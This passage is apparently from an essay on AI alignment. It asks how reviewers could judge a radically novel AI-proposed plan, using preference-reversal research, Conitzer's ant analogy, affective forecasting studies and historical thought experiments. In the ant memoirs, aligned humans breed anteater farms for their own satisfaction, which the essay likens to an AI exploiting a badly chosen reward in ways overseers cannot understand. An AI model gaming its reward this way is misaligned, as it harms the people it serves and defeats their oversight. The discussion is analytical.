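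The researchers repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino with real money. In one pair of bets, the safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, while the other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. Of the gamblers who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent set a higher selling price on the other. After a similar experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen a safe bet three times and priced its rival higher each time, and he said when asked that he was satisfied with his answers.

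Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, whereas a choice has no such starting point. Kim, Seligman and Kable tracked people's eyes and found they looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when bidding. Slovic's general principle behind this is that a feature counts for more when people answer in the units that feature is measured in. Reversals became less common, for example, when the prizes were dinners or cinema passes instead of money. If that principle extends to the forty-year plan, reviewers would give its promise of long life more weight when asked how many years of life they would trade for the plan than when simply asked to choose.

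Slovic adds that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can develop stable preferences between bets by playing many of them. Nobody can try out many forty-year plans. A reviewer whose preference is hidden should keep looking for it, using several methods. One who is constructing a preference should treat her answer as a decision and pay attention to who framed the question. If choosing and rating give her different answers, averaging them doesn't recover an existing preference.

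### When the words stop fitting

Even a firm preference can stop giving guidance if it is stated in concepts that do not apply in the new world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an artificial agent whose goal refers to items in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, those items may not exist there, and the agent can no longer use the goal to choose its actions. De Blanc proposes finding the translation between the two models that makes them behave as similarly as possible, then giving each new state the value of the old states it corresponds to. As a human example, Conitzer mentions that people may care about what happens to ghosts, which creates a difficulty for an AI system that knows there are none.

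Stuart Armstrong's *Model Splintering* (2020) deals with the more general problem of moving from one imperfect model to another. A system that learned to separate blue eggs from red cubes could have used either colour or shape, so its training doesn't determine what it should do with a red egg. Armstrong argues that a system should notice when features that occurred together in training no longer do, and become more cautious or ask for guidance.

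When someone dies today, her body stops working, her experiences end, and her memories disappear, usually all together. Under the forty-year plan, these events could happen separately. Suppose a falling tree kills a woman who lived in a household of three hundred people, all of whom already share nearly all her memories. Any of them can remember her first day at school as she did, and can tell her daughter what she would have thought of the new curtains. In contrast, a six-hundred-year-old man's heart has never stopped, but he has absorbed so many other people's memories that he no longer recognizes his own youth.

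The planner can forecast that 1,000 bodies a year will stop working, that in 40 of those cases the memories will also be lost, and that 5,000 living people will lose touch with everything they once cared about. Even if these figures are exact, a reviewer who wants fewer deaths still has to decide which to reduce. De Blanc's method would look for the state in the new model that behaves most like death does in the old one, but that similarity may have little to do with why she objected to death.

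Two reviewers who both think death is bad may also discover that they object to different things about it. One minds that experience ends, and the other minds the loss of what a person knew and loved. Ordinary deaths involve both losses, so the reviewers never needed to disagree. Scott Alexander describes this pattern in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018). Two closely related qualities, such as grip strength and arm strength, usually go together, but the person with the strongest grip is probably not the person with the strongest arm. Alexander thinks that moral views similarly agree on ordinary cases but recommend very different things at extremes. A planner that searches for exceptionally good outcomes will tend to find plans in the extreme cases where these views disagree. Evidence about what a reviewer approves of in ordinary life cannot show which of these views she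 holds, and she may not hold any of them.

An honest planner can help by reporting the parts of a concept like "an end to death" separately, so that the reviewer does not approve it without seeing the choice it involves. She may find that she cares about one part and not the others. If she has no view about the parts, dividing the concept at least shows her where her preferences stop.

### Judgement outside its training conditions

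Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggests in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that human judgement has a similar weakness. Even AI systems whose goal is to help could put people in situations so new that their values no longer apply or give essentially random answers.

A program trained only on cats and dogs may label a photograph of a fox "dog" with great confidence. Likewise, a reviewer's disgust or delight at shared memory may feel as trustworthy as her reaction to cruelty, so the strength of the feeling is poor evidence that her judgement is still reliable. Someone who knows about foxes can correct the program, but it is not clear who could correct the reviewer. If no fact determines what her values imply about shared memory, her answer may be arbitrary without being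 wrong. She has the same practical reason for caution either way, but better training can bring her closer to the right answer only if there is one.

### Humans aligned with ants

Nobody can give an example of an option that humans could not have thought of, so Conitzer uses an analogy: seven short memoirs by imagined humans whom ants have somehow aligned with the ants' interests. These humans do what the ants want, as ants understand it. In several memoirs, a fungus destroys the colonies. Humans who stick to tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges, never learn about infection. Others understand the fungus but are only allowed to inform the ants, who cannot grasp the explanation. Humans whose every action must be recognizable to ants can lead an infected ant away but are not allowed to use an antifungal.

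In another memoir the humans have more freedom, with worse results. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed the animals on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. This resembles the familiar worry that an AI system will exploit a badly chosen reward. Conitzer adds that the ants could not have foreseen the farms or understood them afterwards. An honest explanation would not help, because ants have no concept of a farm. Human reviewers would be in the same position if they could not understand even the description of a plan.

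One way to prevent such surprises is to protect what the ants care about. In the sixth memoir, the Ant Hill is a sacred concept that humans may not alter. The humans fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy, working to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants stay on Earth, unaware that there are other planets. Conitzer concedes that some people might find this acceptable, but asks whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if it meant slightly different hills. Similarly, reviewers who made the present-day household sacred would rule out households of three hundred without learning whether these were better. They would also still have to decide whether a family that shares memories across two houses is one household.

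The last memoir gives up fixed concepts and tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up on asking them and relies on interpretation. It decides, after much dispute, that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The narrator, a lowly spaceship engineer, builds the ships. This is the kind of question that Conitzer doubts is meaningful, because ants able to form a view on it would have to be very different from ants. The Council could settle for maximizing the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but Conitzer observes that this would reflect the Council's ideas about what is good for ants more than the ants' own. A planner that told reviewers what they would want if they understood more might be doing the same.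 (Proposals to rely on a better-informed version of the reviewer have to deal with this problem.)

Conitzer concludes that many current approaches to alignment do not seem adequate for an AI system that is to people as people are to ants, though they may be valuable for less extreme systems. Aligning such a system really well might require solving the hardest problems in philosophy. Conitzer does not think the task is hopeless, and points out that computer scientists find useful approximate solutions to problems they cannot solve efficiently in general.

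Three possibilities would ease this problem. First, the gap may turn out to be smaller, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions after a lot of study and with help from AI. Conitzer is not convinced, and points to quantum physics, which people still lack a good intuitive understanding of after a century of work. Second, a dangerous system might exceed people in only some abilities, such as speed or engineering, in which case current alignment methods could be useful. Third, *moral realism* may be true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong, and a superintelligent AI would be more likely than people to discover them. A reviewer who believed this could ask the planner whether the forty-year plan was right, even if her own preferences didn't extend to its outcome. But she could not check the answer, and she might not want to act on it. Conitzer imagines, for example,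 that the right thing turns out to be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

The analogy has weak points, some of which Conitzer acknowledges. Ants and humans both evolved, and ants did not create humans, whereas people design AI systems and train them on human writing. People can also recognize that they don't understand something, ask for an explanation and invent new concepts, as they did with germs. A reviewer can follow a description of the forty-year plan, so she understands her situation far better than an ant beside an anteater farm does. Conitzer also assumes that AI will not enhance people's minds. The forty-year plan would change minds a great deal, which weakens the comparison with ants but raises the lobotomy objection again.

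### Values that may carry over

Some values may be general enough to apply even in radically new worlds. People who have never lived in a household of three hundred would still object if its members spent their days in agony. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to expect such values to be widely shared. Living things must keep themselves alive, and natural selection has given them internal signals that steer them away from danger before it kills them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. People accordingly dislike pain, hunger, cold and exclusion, and would presumably still dislike them in unfamiliar surroundings.

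If human preferences are described with several utility functions, all the functions agree on these matters. They can support a floor like davidad's, which rules out plans that cause widespread suffering but does not rank the rest. But even these matters may be hard to judge in unusual cases. If three hundred people share the memory of one man's grief, it is unclear whether the plan has spread his suffering or eased it. An aversion that evolved as a warning may also persist where there is no danger, so a reviewer's horror at merging memories could be an insight or a false alarm.

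Heylighen also doubts that anyone could write down a complete utility function for the real world, because too many interacting things matter. Drawing on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, Heylighen describes achieving a goal as keeping many variables within acceptable limits. A reviewer who accepts this can set limits on pain, hunger and isolation without giving the plan a total score.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong basis for alignment, even in a familiar world. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and a preference ranking loses much of what those values mean. Some values may also have no common measure, so a rational person need not be able to rank every pair of options. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which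 the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

On this view, a reviewer who cannot rank the forty-year plan against the present can still do her job by asking whether the planner is behaving as a good public adviser should, and whether the people whose lives the plan would change could accept the terms on which the planner makes proposals. She already has some idea of what to expect from advisers, doctors and architects. But the standards for architects assume that clients can tell whether they want, for example, a house with four bedrooms, and usually they can. A planner that proposes new kinds of household, and new kinds of people to live in them, needs standards for clients who cannot tell whether they want what it proposes, and no one has negotiated those standards yet.

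## How well people predict their own feelings about unfamiliar lives

A reviewer who has no settled preference about the forty-year plan may try to imagine how she would feel living under it. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. Paul holds that people cannot do this by imagination for a truly new kind of experience. Psychologists have tested such predictions for more familiar events, such as missing a promotion or needing dialysis, where they can compare the predictions with how people in that situation actually feel.

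### Which parts of a feeling people can predict

In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) divide a forecast of one's own feelings into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad (its *valence*), which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, and how long it will last. People usually get the valence right. In one experiment, students competed for a hypothetical date. Every forecaster expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and the winners were happier on average.

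People can also predict which emotion they will feel if the event is simple. People who read descriptions of photographs correctly expected one of a snarling wolf to frighten them more than one of a kissing couple. Reactions to complicated social situations are harder to predict. Women who imagined a job interview with sexually harassing questions expected to feel mainly anger. When an interviewer actually asked women these questions, their main reaction was fear, and relatively few reported anger.

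People most often mispredict how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last. They tend to overestimate how much an event will affect their feelings, which Wilson and Gilbert call the *impact bias*. The bias can affect people's choices. In a version of the dating experiment, researchers offered participants a herbal drug said to improve mood. People who only imagined losing chose a larger dose than people who had lost.

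Two of Wilson and Gilbert's observations are discouraging for a reviewer of the forty-year plan. They think people best predict whether something will feel good or bad when they have some experience of it. Someone about to ride a roller coaster for the first time, for example, might expect a thrill and have a horrible time. They also describe a study in which people imagined a good day tomorrow as including friends and a chemistry test, but a good day a year from now as including friends and good music, with no test. A reviewer who imagines a day forty years from now may likewise leave out many of its unpleasant parts.

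### Why people expect feelings to last

One cause of the impact bias is *focalism*, the tendency to concentrate on a single event and forget everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who predict how they will feel after their team wins. They think about the game and overlook the deadline at work and the car that needs repairing. A reviewer who imagines sharing memories with three hundred people may similarly forget that she would still eat breakfast, have sore knees, and spend most of her afternoons thinking about other things.

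People also underestimate how well they cope. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel et al., 1998) uses the term "psychological immune system" for the ways people make the best of bad news, such as finding excuses for a failure or deciding that they never wanted the prize. People rarely notice themselves doing this, so they leave it out of their forecasts. Since it repairs bad moods but does little to improve good ones, neglecting it should make people overestimate how long they will be miserable more than how long they will be happy. It also works best when nobody draws attention to it. A man may convince himself that he never loved the wife who left him, but stop believing it when a friend reminds him of the sonnets he wrote for her.

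A third cause is that people overlook hedonic adaptation, the weakening of the feelings that good or bad circumstances produce (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999, *Hedonic adaptation*). People adapt partly by coping, but they also get used to things, such as a noisy road or a larger salary.

People sometimes mispredict their feelings because they imagine the wrong event. Gilbert and colleagues point out that "going blind" could mean slowly losing one's sight to a congenital condition or losing it suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. An honest planner could do much to prevent this error by describing the outcome in detail. It could also remind a reviewer that ordinary parts of her day, such as breakfast, would continue, but it would have more trouble making her feel how quickly she would stop noticing what had changed.

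### Academics and voters

Gilbert and colleagues tested these ideas at the University of Texas at Austin. They asked 33 assistant professors, who did not yet know whether they would get tenure, to predict how happy they would be in general at various times after a favourable or unfavourable decision. They also asked 47 people who had received tenure there in the previous ten years, and 20 who had not, how happy they were now. The scale ran from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

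| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5, with tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Years 1–5, without tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years 6–10, with tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Years 6–10, without tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but the two groups who had lived through it differed by only about half a point. Their forecasts for the later years were accurate, so they understood that people recover and were wrong only about how soon.

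This well-known evidence is limited. Only seven people in the study had failed to get tenure within the previous five years. The study also compared one group's forecasts with a different group's reported happiness, and the people who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it.

A second study avoided that problem by following the same people through the 1994 election for governor of Texas, although the researchers reached only 25 of their 57 voters a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had predicted a happiness of 4.07 if she lost. They reported 5.33, slightly more than before the vote. On another seven-point scale, their rating of how good a governor the winner, George W. Bush, would be rose from 2.93 to 3.60. They had not expected this change, and it happened before he took office. This may be the more worrying result for reviewers, because it shows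 that people can judge an outcome more favourably, as well as feel better about it than they predicted, once they are stuck with it.

### Lottery winners and dialysis patients

The best-known study of adaptation, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events. A sample of 22 winners is too small to rule out a moderate effect, although many people have concluded from the study that nothing changes anyone's happiness for long. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, 48 per cent of the winners whom the researchers approached did not take part. Replication Index (2026) also objects that the theory behind the study fails to explain couples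 who stay happy together for fifty years.

In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw, having fixed their method of analysis beforehand. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, largely because they were more satisfied with their finances. The difference lasted for more than a decade and showed no sign of fading.

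The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. The researchers asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10 and, separately, asked how satisfied they were with their lives, according to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from SOFI, their institute in Stockholm. Money evidently improved people's opinion of their lives more than it improved how they felt. So even for something as familiar as money, whether an outcome is worth having depends partly on which of these a reviewer cares about. In the formula for expected utility, u(*o*) could stand for either.

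In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) recorded people's moods throughout the day instead of relying on their general impressions of their own happiness. They studied 49 patients with kidney failure, most of whom would have needed a machine to filter their blood for about three hours, three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Each participant carried a palmtop computer for a week. When it beeped, at random times about every 90 minutes for most participants, they rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

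The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy participants imagined having been on dialysis for at least a year, they predicted an average mood of −0.38. They predicted a negative mood when the patients' was positive, a kind of error that Riis and colleagues describe as rare.

The patients made a similar mistake in the other direction. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if their kidneys had never failed, well above what the healthy people reported. They had adapted over the years without realizing it. Riis and colleagues suggest that they may have been imagining the joy of getting well instead of the ordinary mood of someone who has never been ill.

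A patient might use "very pleasant" for a feeling that a healthy person would call only slightly pleasant. Riis and colleagues cannot rule this out but doubt it, because in their other research the gap between patients' ratings and outsiders' expectations persists on scales that leave less room for interpretation. Only about a third of the patients they approached agreed to take part, although those who declined reported similar moods. Riis and colleagues also acknowledge that people value more than mood. A healthy person may fear kidney failure because it would interfere with her work or change who she is, and that fear would not be mistaken just because she would usually be cheerful.

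### Whether the questions create the error

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that the usual method exaggerates the impact bias. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time afterwards. Later they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may think the first question asks how she will feel when she thinks about the loss. She would then predict her feelings about the loss but later report her general happiness.

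Researchers studied 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Shortly after Obama won, they asked some students how happy they were in general and others how happy they were about his victory. Both sides had predicted more extreme feelings than the students reported in general. But McCain's supporters had accurately predicted how they would feel about the result itself, and Obama's were slightly happier about it than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for the question about the victory and only 0.30 for the general one. In a follow-up study, at least three-quarters of the people who answered the general forecasting question said they had taken it to be about the election.

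Gilbert and colleagues had already considered the difference between the questions in 1998, and argued that forecasters who forget they will have other things on their minds are simply showing focalism. Levine and colleagues reply that focalism means understanding a question but answering it wrongly, whereas their participants were answering a different question. When they made the distinction clear to students about to take an exam, the students predicted a general happiness of 5.14 out of 9 after a disappointing grade, compared with 4.33 under the usual wording.

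In a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 9,870 participants, people overestimated their future feelings by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect, when researchers waited after the event and then asked how they felt in general. The overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations when researchers waited and asked how people felt about the event, and close to zero when they asked about the event immediately.

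Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others and merged conditions designed to produce opposite results. Their recalculation raised the last two figures to 0.53 and 0.50. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of these changes but noted that the delayed general questions still produced a larger error than the rest.

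In one experiment, people predicted how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death, giving an average of 4.92 out of 9. Readers who rated their feelings immediately afterward averaged 4.33, which is not reliably different. Those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. People seem fairly good at predicting how they will feel while the cause has their full attention, but bad at predicting how soon their attention will shift to something else.

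Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. A question about how happy reviewers would be in a household of three hundred should therefore specify whether it means their general mood or how they would feel when thinking about life there. A resident might be very sad whenever she thought about her lost privacy, but if she thought about it only twice a year, it would have little effect on her general mood.

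### Asking someone who has been there

A forecaster who can't rely on imagination can ask someone who has had the experience. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in 2009 by asking women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and read a profile. Others learned only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed meeting him, and their predictions were more accurate. This supports the philosophers who think people can learn from testimony how good an experience is without learning what it is like.

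Matt Coleman recommends the same strategy in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. For choices that people face repeatedly, he also suggests keeping track of how they felt last time and how quickly the feeling faded.

The stranger's report works because she has been on the whole date, including the parts nobody would think to imagine, and because people often react alike. Neither of Coleman's suggestions can be used for the forty-year plan, because nobody has lived under it and a reviewer can't approve it several times and learn from her mistakes. She could ask people who grew up in large communes, but those people had private memories and expected to die.

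A reliable planner could forecast what residents would report, and even the reviewer's own mood after twenty years in a household. She should trust such a forecast over her imagination about how she would feel. She might find this difficult, since the dialysis patients misjudged the effect of their illness even with years of their own moods as evidence. The lobotomy objection would still apply, because the plan would have shaped the residents' tastes, while a speed date barely changes a woman's.

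### From dialysis to the forty-year plan

Psychologists have mostly studied one change at a time in a society that otherwise stays the same. Frederick and Loewenstein's review, for instance, covers adaptation to noise, prison, bereavement, disability, food, erotic images, wealth and cosmetic surgery. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that transformative experiences are hard to produce on demand in a laboratory, though psychedelic drugs are a notable exception.

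Reviewers can infer only a limited amount from the existing studies. Dialysis patients can still work, exercise and watch television, so they have plenty to think about besides their illness. The forty-year plan would change work, family, ageing and death together, and might leave people with fewer familiar things to rely on. It could also interfere with coping. If the psychological immune system works best unobserved, it may work badly in a household where three hundred people can remember the sonnets. But the household might also offer comforts that nobody has now. The existing studies don't show which effect would be larger, though the planner's forecasts could.

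A forecast of people's feelings would still not show whether they would endorse an outcome. In a study described by Levine and colleagues, people recorded their emotions in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months later, their everyday emotions were no different from before, yet they felt intensely sad, anxious and angry when asked about the attacks. Anyone who judged the attacks by the diaries would have concluded that they hardly mattered. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examined whether people can forecast changes in their enduring psychological traits as well as their emotions. Forecasts of traits are closer to what a reviewer needs to know about herself.

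Adaptation can mislead reviewers into rejecting a good plan or approving a bad one. Riis and colleagues mention patients who might refuse a colostomy because they overestimate how miserable it would make them. Reviewers could reject the forty-year plan for the same reason, even though they would have found the household as ordinary as a flat after a few years. But people can also adapt to things they would have been right to refuse, and their contentment, though real, would be a poor reason to have approved the plan.

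Suppose the planner forecasts average moods on the scale from the dialysis study. It gives 0.80 if society continues as it is, 0.78 under the forty-year plan, and 0.75 under a version in which nobody may ever leave their household. If people adapt to most things, we should expect figures about this close together, whatever the plans contain. A reviewer who ranked the plans by mood would put the locked households only 0.03 behind the open ones. (Using reported happiness as a target raises further problems.)

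She could ask instead what the residents would change if they could. The dialysis patients were in a good mood most of the time but still believed they would have been happier with working kidneys, so people can be content and still wish for something else. If the planner forecast that many residents of the locked households would want to leave, she would learn more from that than from the difference of 0.03. If it forecast that none would, she would have to find out whether they had good reasons to stay or had stopped imagining that they could leave.

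## Whether people of past centuries would have approved of the present

People of earlier centuries could not have imagined the present in any detail, so to someone from 1700 it would be a radically novel outcome. Nobody has lived under the forty-year plan, but we know the present well, so we can ask whether such a person would have approved of it, and what it would tell us if he did not. The answer depends on whether he sees the present briefly, studies it for years, or lives in it.

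### A merchant of 1700

Suppose that three hundred years ago a planner had offered a Boston merchant a plan that would produce today's city. The merchant was a devout Puritan who had buried three of his seven children. He expected obedience from his wife, his servants and the enslaved man in his household.

Suppose first that he gets a single day in the new Boston. He learns that nearly every child born there grows up, which he might think worth almost any sacrifice. He finds strawberries on sale in February, and poor people who are fat. But it is Sunday, the shops are open, and most people have not gone to church. Two men are getting married, and a woman is conducting the service. Wives can vote, own property and leave their husbands. Nobody takes off his hat to the merchant, and a descendant of slaves sits as a judge. He would probably go home and vote against the plan, though he might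 have voted for it if he had seen only a children's hospital for a morning.

The merchant also learns little in a day about what would still matter to him later. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to it for a while. Streets paved with gold may sound wonderful to a tired peasant but be less fun two months later. The merchant would similarly get used to eating strawberries, and probably to seeing bare legs.

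Suppose that he stays in 1700 and studies the present for ten years, with a planner to answer his questions. Some of his objections rest on predictions. He may expect a state that tolerates Catholics and atheists to collapse into civil war, and he can learn that this did not happen in Boston. He can also find arguments against slavery in his own religion. The Boston judge Samuel Sewall published a tract in 1700 in which he argued against slavery on the grounds that everyone descends from Adam. But study could also make him more hostile. He believes that souls live forever, so once he understands how many of the surviving children grow up without his faith, their survival may console him less, and no further fact about Boston would change that. He would probably end up approving of the medicine and perhaps of abolition, but not of the empty churches.

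Finally, suppose he moves to the present at thirty-five and stays for thirty years. He is miserable at first because he has lost his authority and his friends. Then one daughter becomes a surgeon, and he comes to like his neighbours. He may eventually endorse much of what once disgusted him, and his children almost certainly will. The lobotomy objection applies to him too, although thirty years of conversation is a more acceptable way to change someone's mind than surgery.

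### Old utopias and people who changed societies

Historical evidence, such as the utopias people wrote, can improve only slightly on this guesswork. In Louis-Sébastien Mercier's novel *The Year 2440* (1771), the narrator wakes in a future Paris that has rejected slavery, but a king still reigns and wives still depend on their husbands. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) describes a Boston of 2000 where music reaches homes by telephone, everyone receives an equal share of the nation's wealth, and citizens serve in an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45. People in the real Boston of 2000 could easily listen to music at home, but their incomes were far from equal. Mercier might therefore have objected to some later changes, such as the greater independence of wives, and Bellamy to the inequality that remained. But both were reformers criticizing their own societies, so their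 novels are a poor guide to what their neighbours wanted, or to what either man would have thought after ten years of study.

A good world may also sound bad when it is described. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports a survey in which several hundred people rated various utopias, and none averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to portray many ways of life at once, and alien because they leave out countless things that people value but cannot easily name. When he read about *Walden Two*, a novel in which a community raises its children together, he pictured having to be friends with everyone he doesn't like. He suggests that a description of today's world could sound like a horrible dystopia to most people of a thousand years ago, or even fifty.

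The utopia that scored best in the survey emphasized freedom and left daily life mostly to the reader's imagination. A planner could describe the forty-year plan the same way, and more reviewers might like it, but they would know less about what they were approving. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky instead offers a range of utopias, from the present with a few improvements to a world nothing like it. He expects the radical end to sound both more perfect and more frightening.

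People who have moved between very different societies can at least compare life in each. Franklin, in *Letter from Benjamin Franklin to Peter Collinson* (1753), wrote that young colonists captured by Native Americans and later ransomed by their friends soon grew disgusted with colonial life and escaped back to the woods. One man who inherited a good estate found it troublesome to look after, so he gave it to his younger brother and left with a gun and a coat. Franklin added that Native children raised by colonists went back to Native life for good after a single trip with their relatives. If upbringing alone decided what people approve of, those children should have stayed with the colonists. The fact that both groups preferred the same society would be some evidence that life in it was better.

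Franklin knew the story of the estate only by hearsay, and he told it to support a theory that people naturally prefer ease to work. In *Crossing the Cultural Divide*, Vaughan and Richter tested the claim against New England's records and found a much less one-sided exchange, in which the colonists probably won more converts than they lost. They quote a promotional tract from 1643 with the opposite story to Franklin's, that Native children in English homes could not bear to return to their own people. They conclude that few Native people and even fewer colonists crossed over.

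People who did cross from one society to the other had often formed new ties there. The Library of Congress' *Attack on Deerfield* mentions Mary Jemison, whom French soldiers and Shawnee warriors captured in 1758. She refused to leave the Seneca, but by then a Seneca family had adopted her, and she later married a Seneca warrior. She may have refused more because she was attached to particular people than because she judged the Seneca way of life to be better.

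Jemmy Button had lived in both of the societies he compared. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Orundellico (Jemmy Button)*, he was a fourteen-year-old Yahgan boy from Tierra del Fuego when the captain of HMS *Beagle* took him hostage in 1830. He went to school near London, came to like fine clothes and boots, and could barely speak his own language when the ship brought him home. When the crew visited him the following year, he was thin and almost naked, and had married. He used his knife and fork correctly at the captain's table, and Charles Darwin recorded that he was happy and did not wish to return to England.

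The English visitors had expected him to be miserable, so they had little reason to invent that answer. But he was one man, he had first gone to England as a captive, and leaving again would have meant losing his wife. He also kept his English name for life and, more than twenty years later, asked for clothes before taking tea with an English woman. Everyone in these stories also moved between societies that already existed, while the merchant would have to cross three centuries.

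### Distrusting our recoil, or our approval

One argument for discounting a reviewer's disgust at the forty-year plan is that people of 1700 would have vetoed changes we consider good, such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women. Their disgust was a poor guide, and ours is probably no better. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* supports this argument with the example of Benjamin Franklin. Yudkowsky thinks that Franklin, though clever and forward-looking, would be amazed, disgusted and frightened by the early twenty-first century, even while agreeing that life had improved. A better future would probably shock us too, partly because it is better.

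The claim that people of past centuries would have vetoed the present is true only of some of them. An enslaved man in a merchant's household would not have vetoed abolition. A panel of merchants would have vetoed it because he had no seat, and giving him one would have helped more than teaching the merchants to distrust their feelings.

The argument also picks its examples from recoils that now look mistaken. The merchant would have recoiled from poison gas and extermination camps as well, and rightly. Yudkowsky makes a related point against his own side: most possible changes are for the worse, so being shocking is no sign of being right. Suppose people recoil from 80 per cent of good radical changes and 95 per cent of bad ones, and one radical plan in ten is good. The probability that a plan is good, given that reviewers recoil from it, is then

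(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09.

Before anyone reacted, the probability that the plan was good was 0.10. With these invented figures, the recoil is almost no evidence about the plan, but ignoring it still leaves a 0.90 probability that the plan is bad. A planner that searches for good plans should improve those odds, though for a reason unrelated to anyone's disgust.

Getting over the shock doesn't help much in judging the outcome either. Yudkowsky once tried to invent a future that was arguably better but offended him as much as possible. In it, people had abolished textbooks and treated talking about science in public like giving away the end of a film. He soon began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks was a good idea, and had to make an effort not to be drawn in. The idea may have appealed to him because it was right about science, or only because he had spent so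 long with the story.

A second argument is that our approval of the present is weak evidence that the present is good, because our society shaped us to approve of it and any other society would have done the same to its members. The objection applies to hindsight evaluation in general, in which people judge an outcome after it has shaped them.

Yet people often disapprove of the societies that formed them. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said morality had declined. Answers from 59 other countries were similar. But when pollsters asked about current behaviour, such as whether people had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, the answers barely changed. They conclude that the decline is an illusion, and suggest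 that people notice bad behaviour more than good but that bad memories fade faster than good ones. In line with this, participants thought the decline had begun at about the time they were born, and saw none in the forty years before that.

In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander replies that most questions about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. He also points out that the share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from about 45 to 30 per cent over fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert count this fall as negligible because the year explains so little of the variation between individual answers.

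His more important objection is that whether morality declined depends on the standard used. Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately left out matters on which Americans disagree, such as going to church. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality largely meant churchgoing and chastity. By that standard morality did decline, because church membership fell from 75 to 50 per cent by 2020 and premarital sex rose from 20 to 75 per cent. The merchant would agree with Alexander's churchgoer. Surveys about kindness and honesty may show that he is wrong to expect a city of thieves, but they cannot refute his beliefs about God.

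People do not automatically approve of the world they grew up in, but they tend to criticize it by standards they learned there. Residents born under the forty-year plan might well complain that households were warmer when they were children, but they would be less likely to object to households having three hundred members.

Approval can also come from upbringing and still be correct, just as a child can be right that seven eights are fifty-six when she believes it only because a teacher told her so. Approval is some evidence if people changed their minds because they heard good arguments, but it is worthless as evidence if the same process would have led them to approve even if they were wrong, as in the lobotomy case.

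The argument about the veto assumes that abolition was an improvement. If our approval of the present proved nothing, we could not cite it to show that the merchant was wrong. Anyone who uses both arguments therefore needs a reason for condemning slavery that doesn't depend on having grown up after it. The enslaved man had such a reason in 1700, and Sewall offered the merchant another.

### What a theory of moral progress can supply

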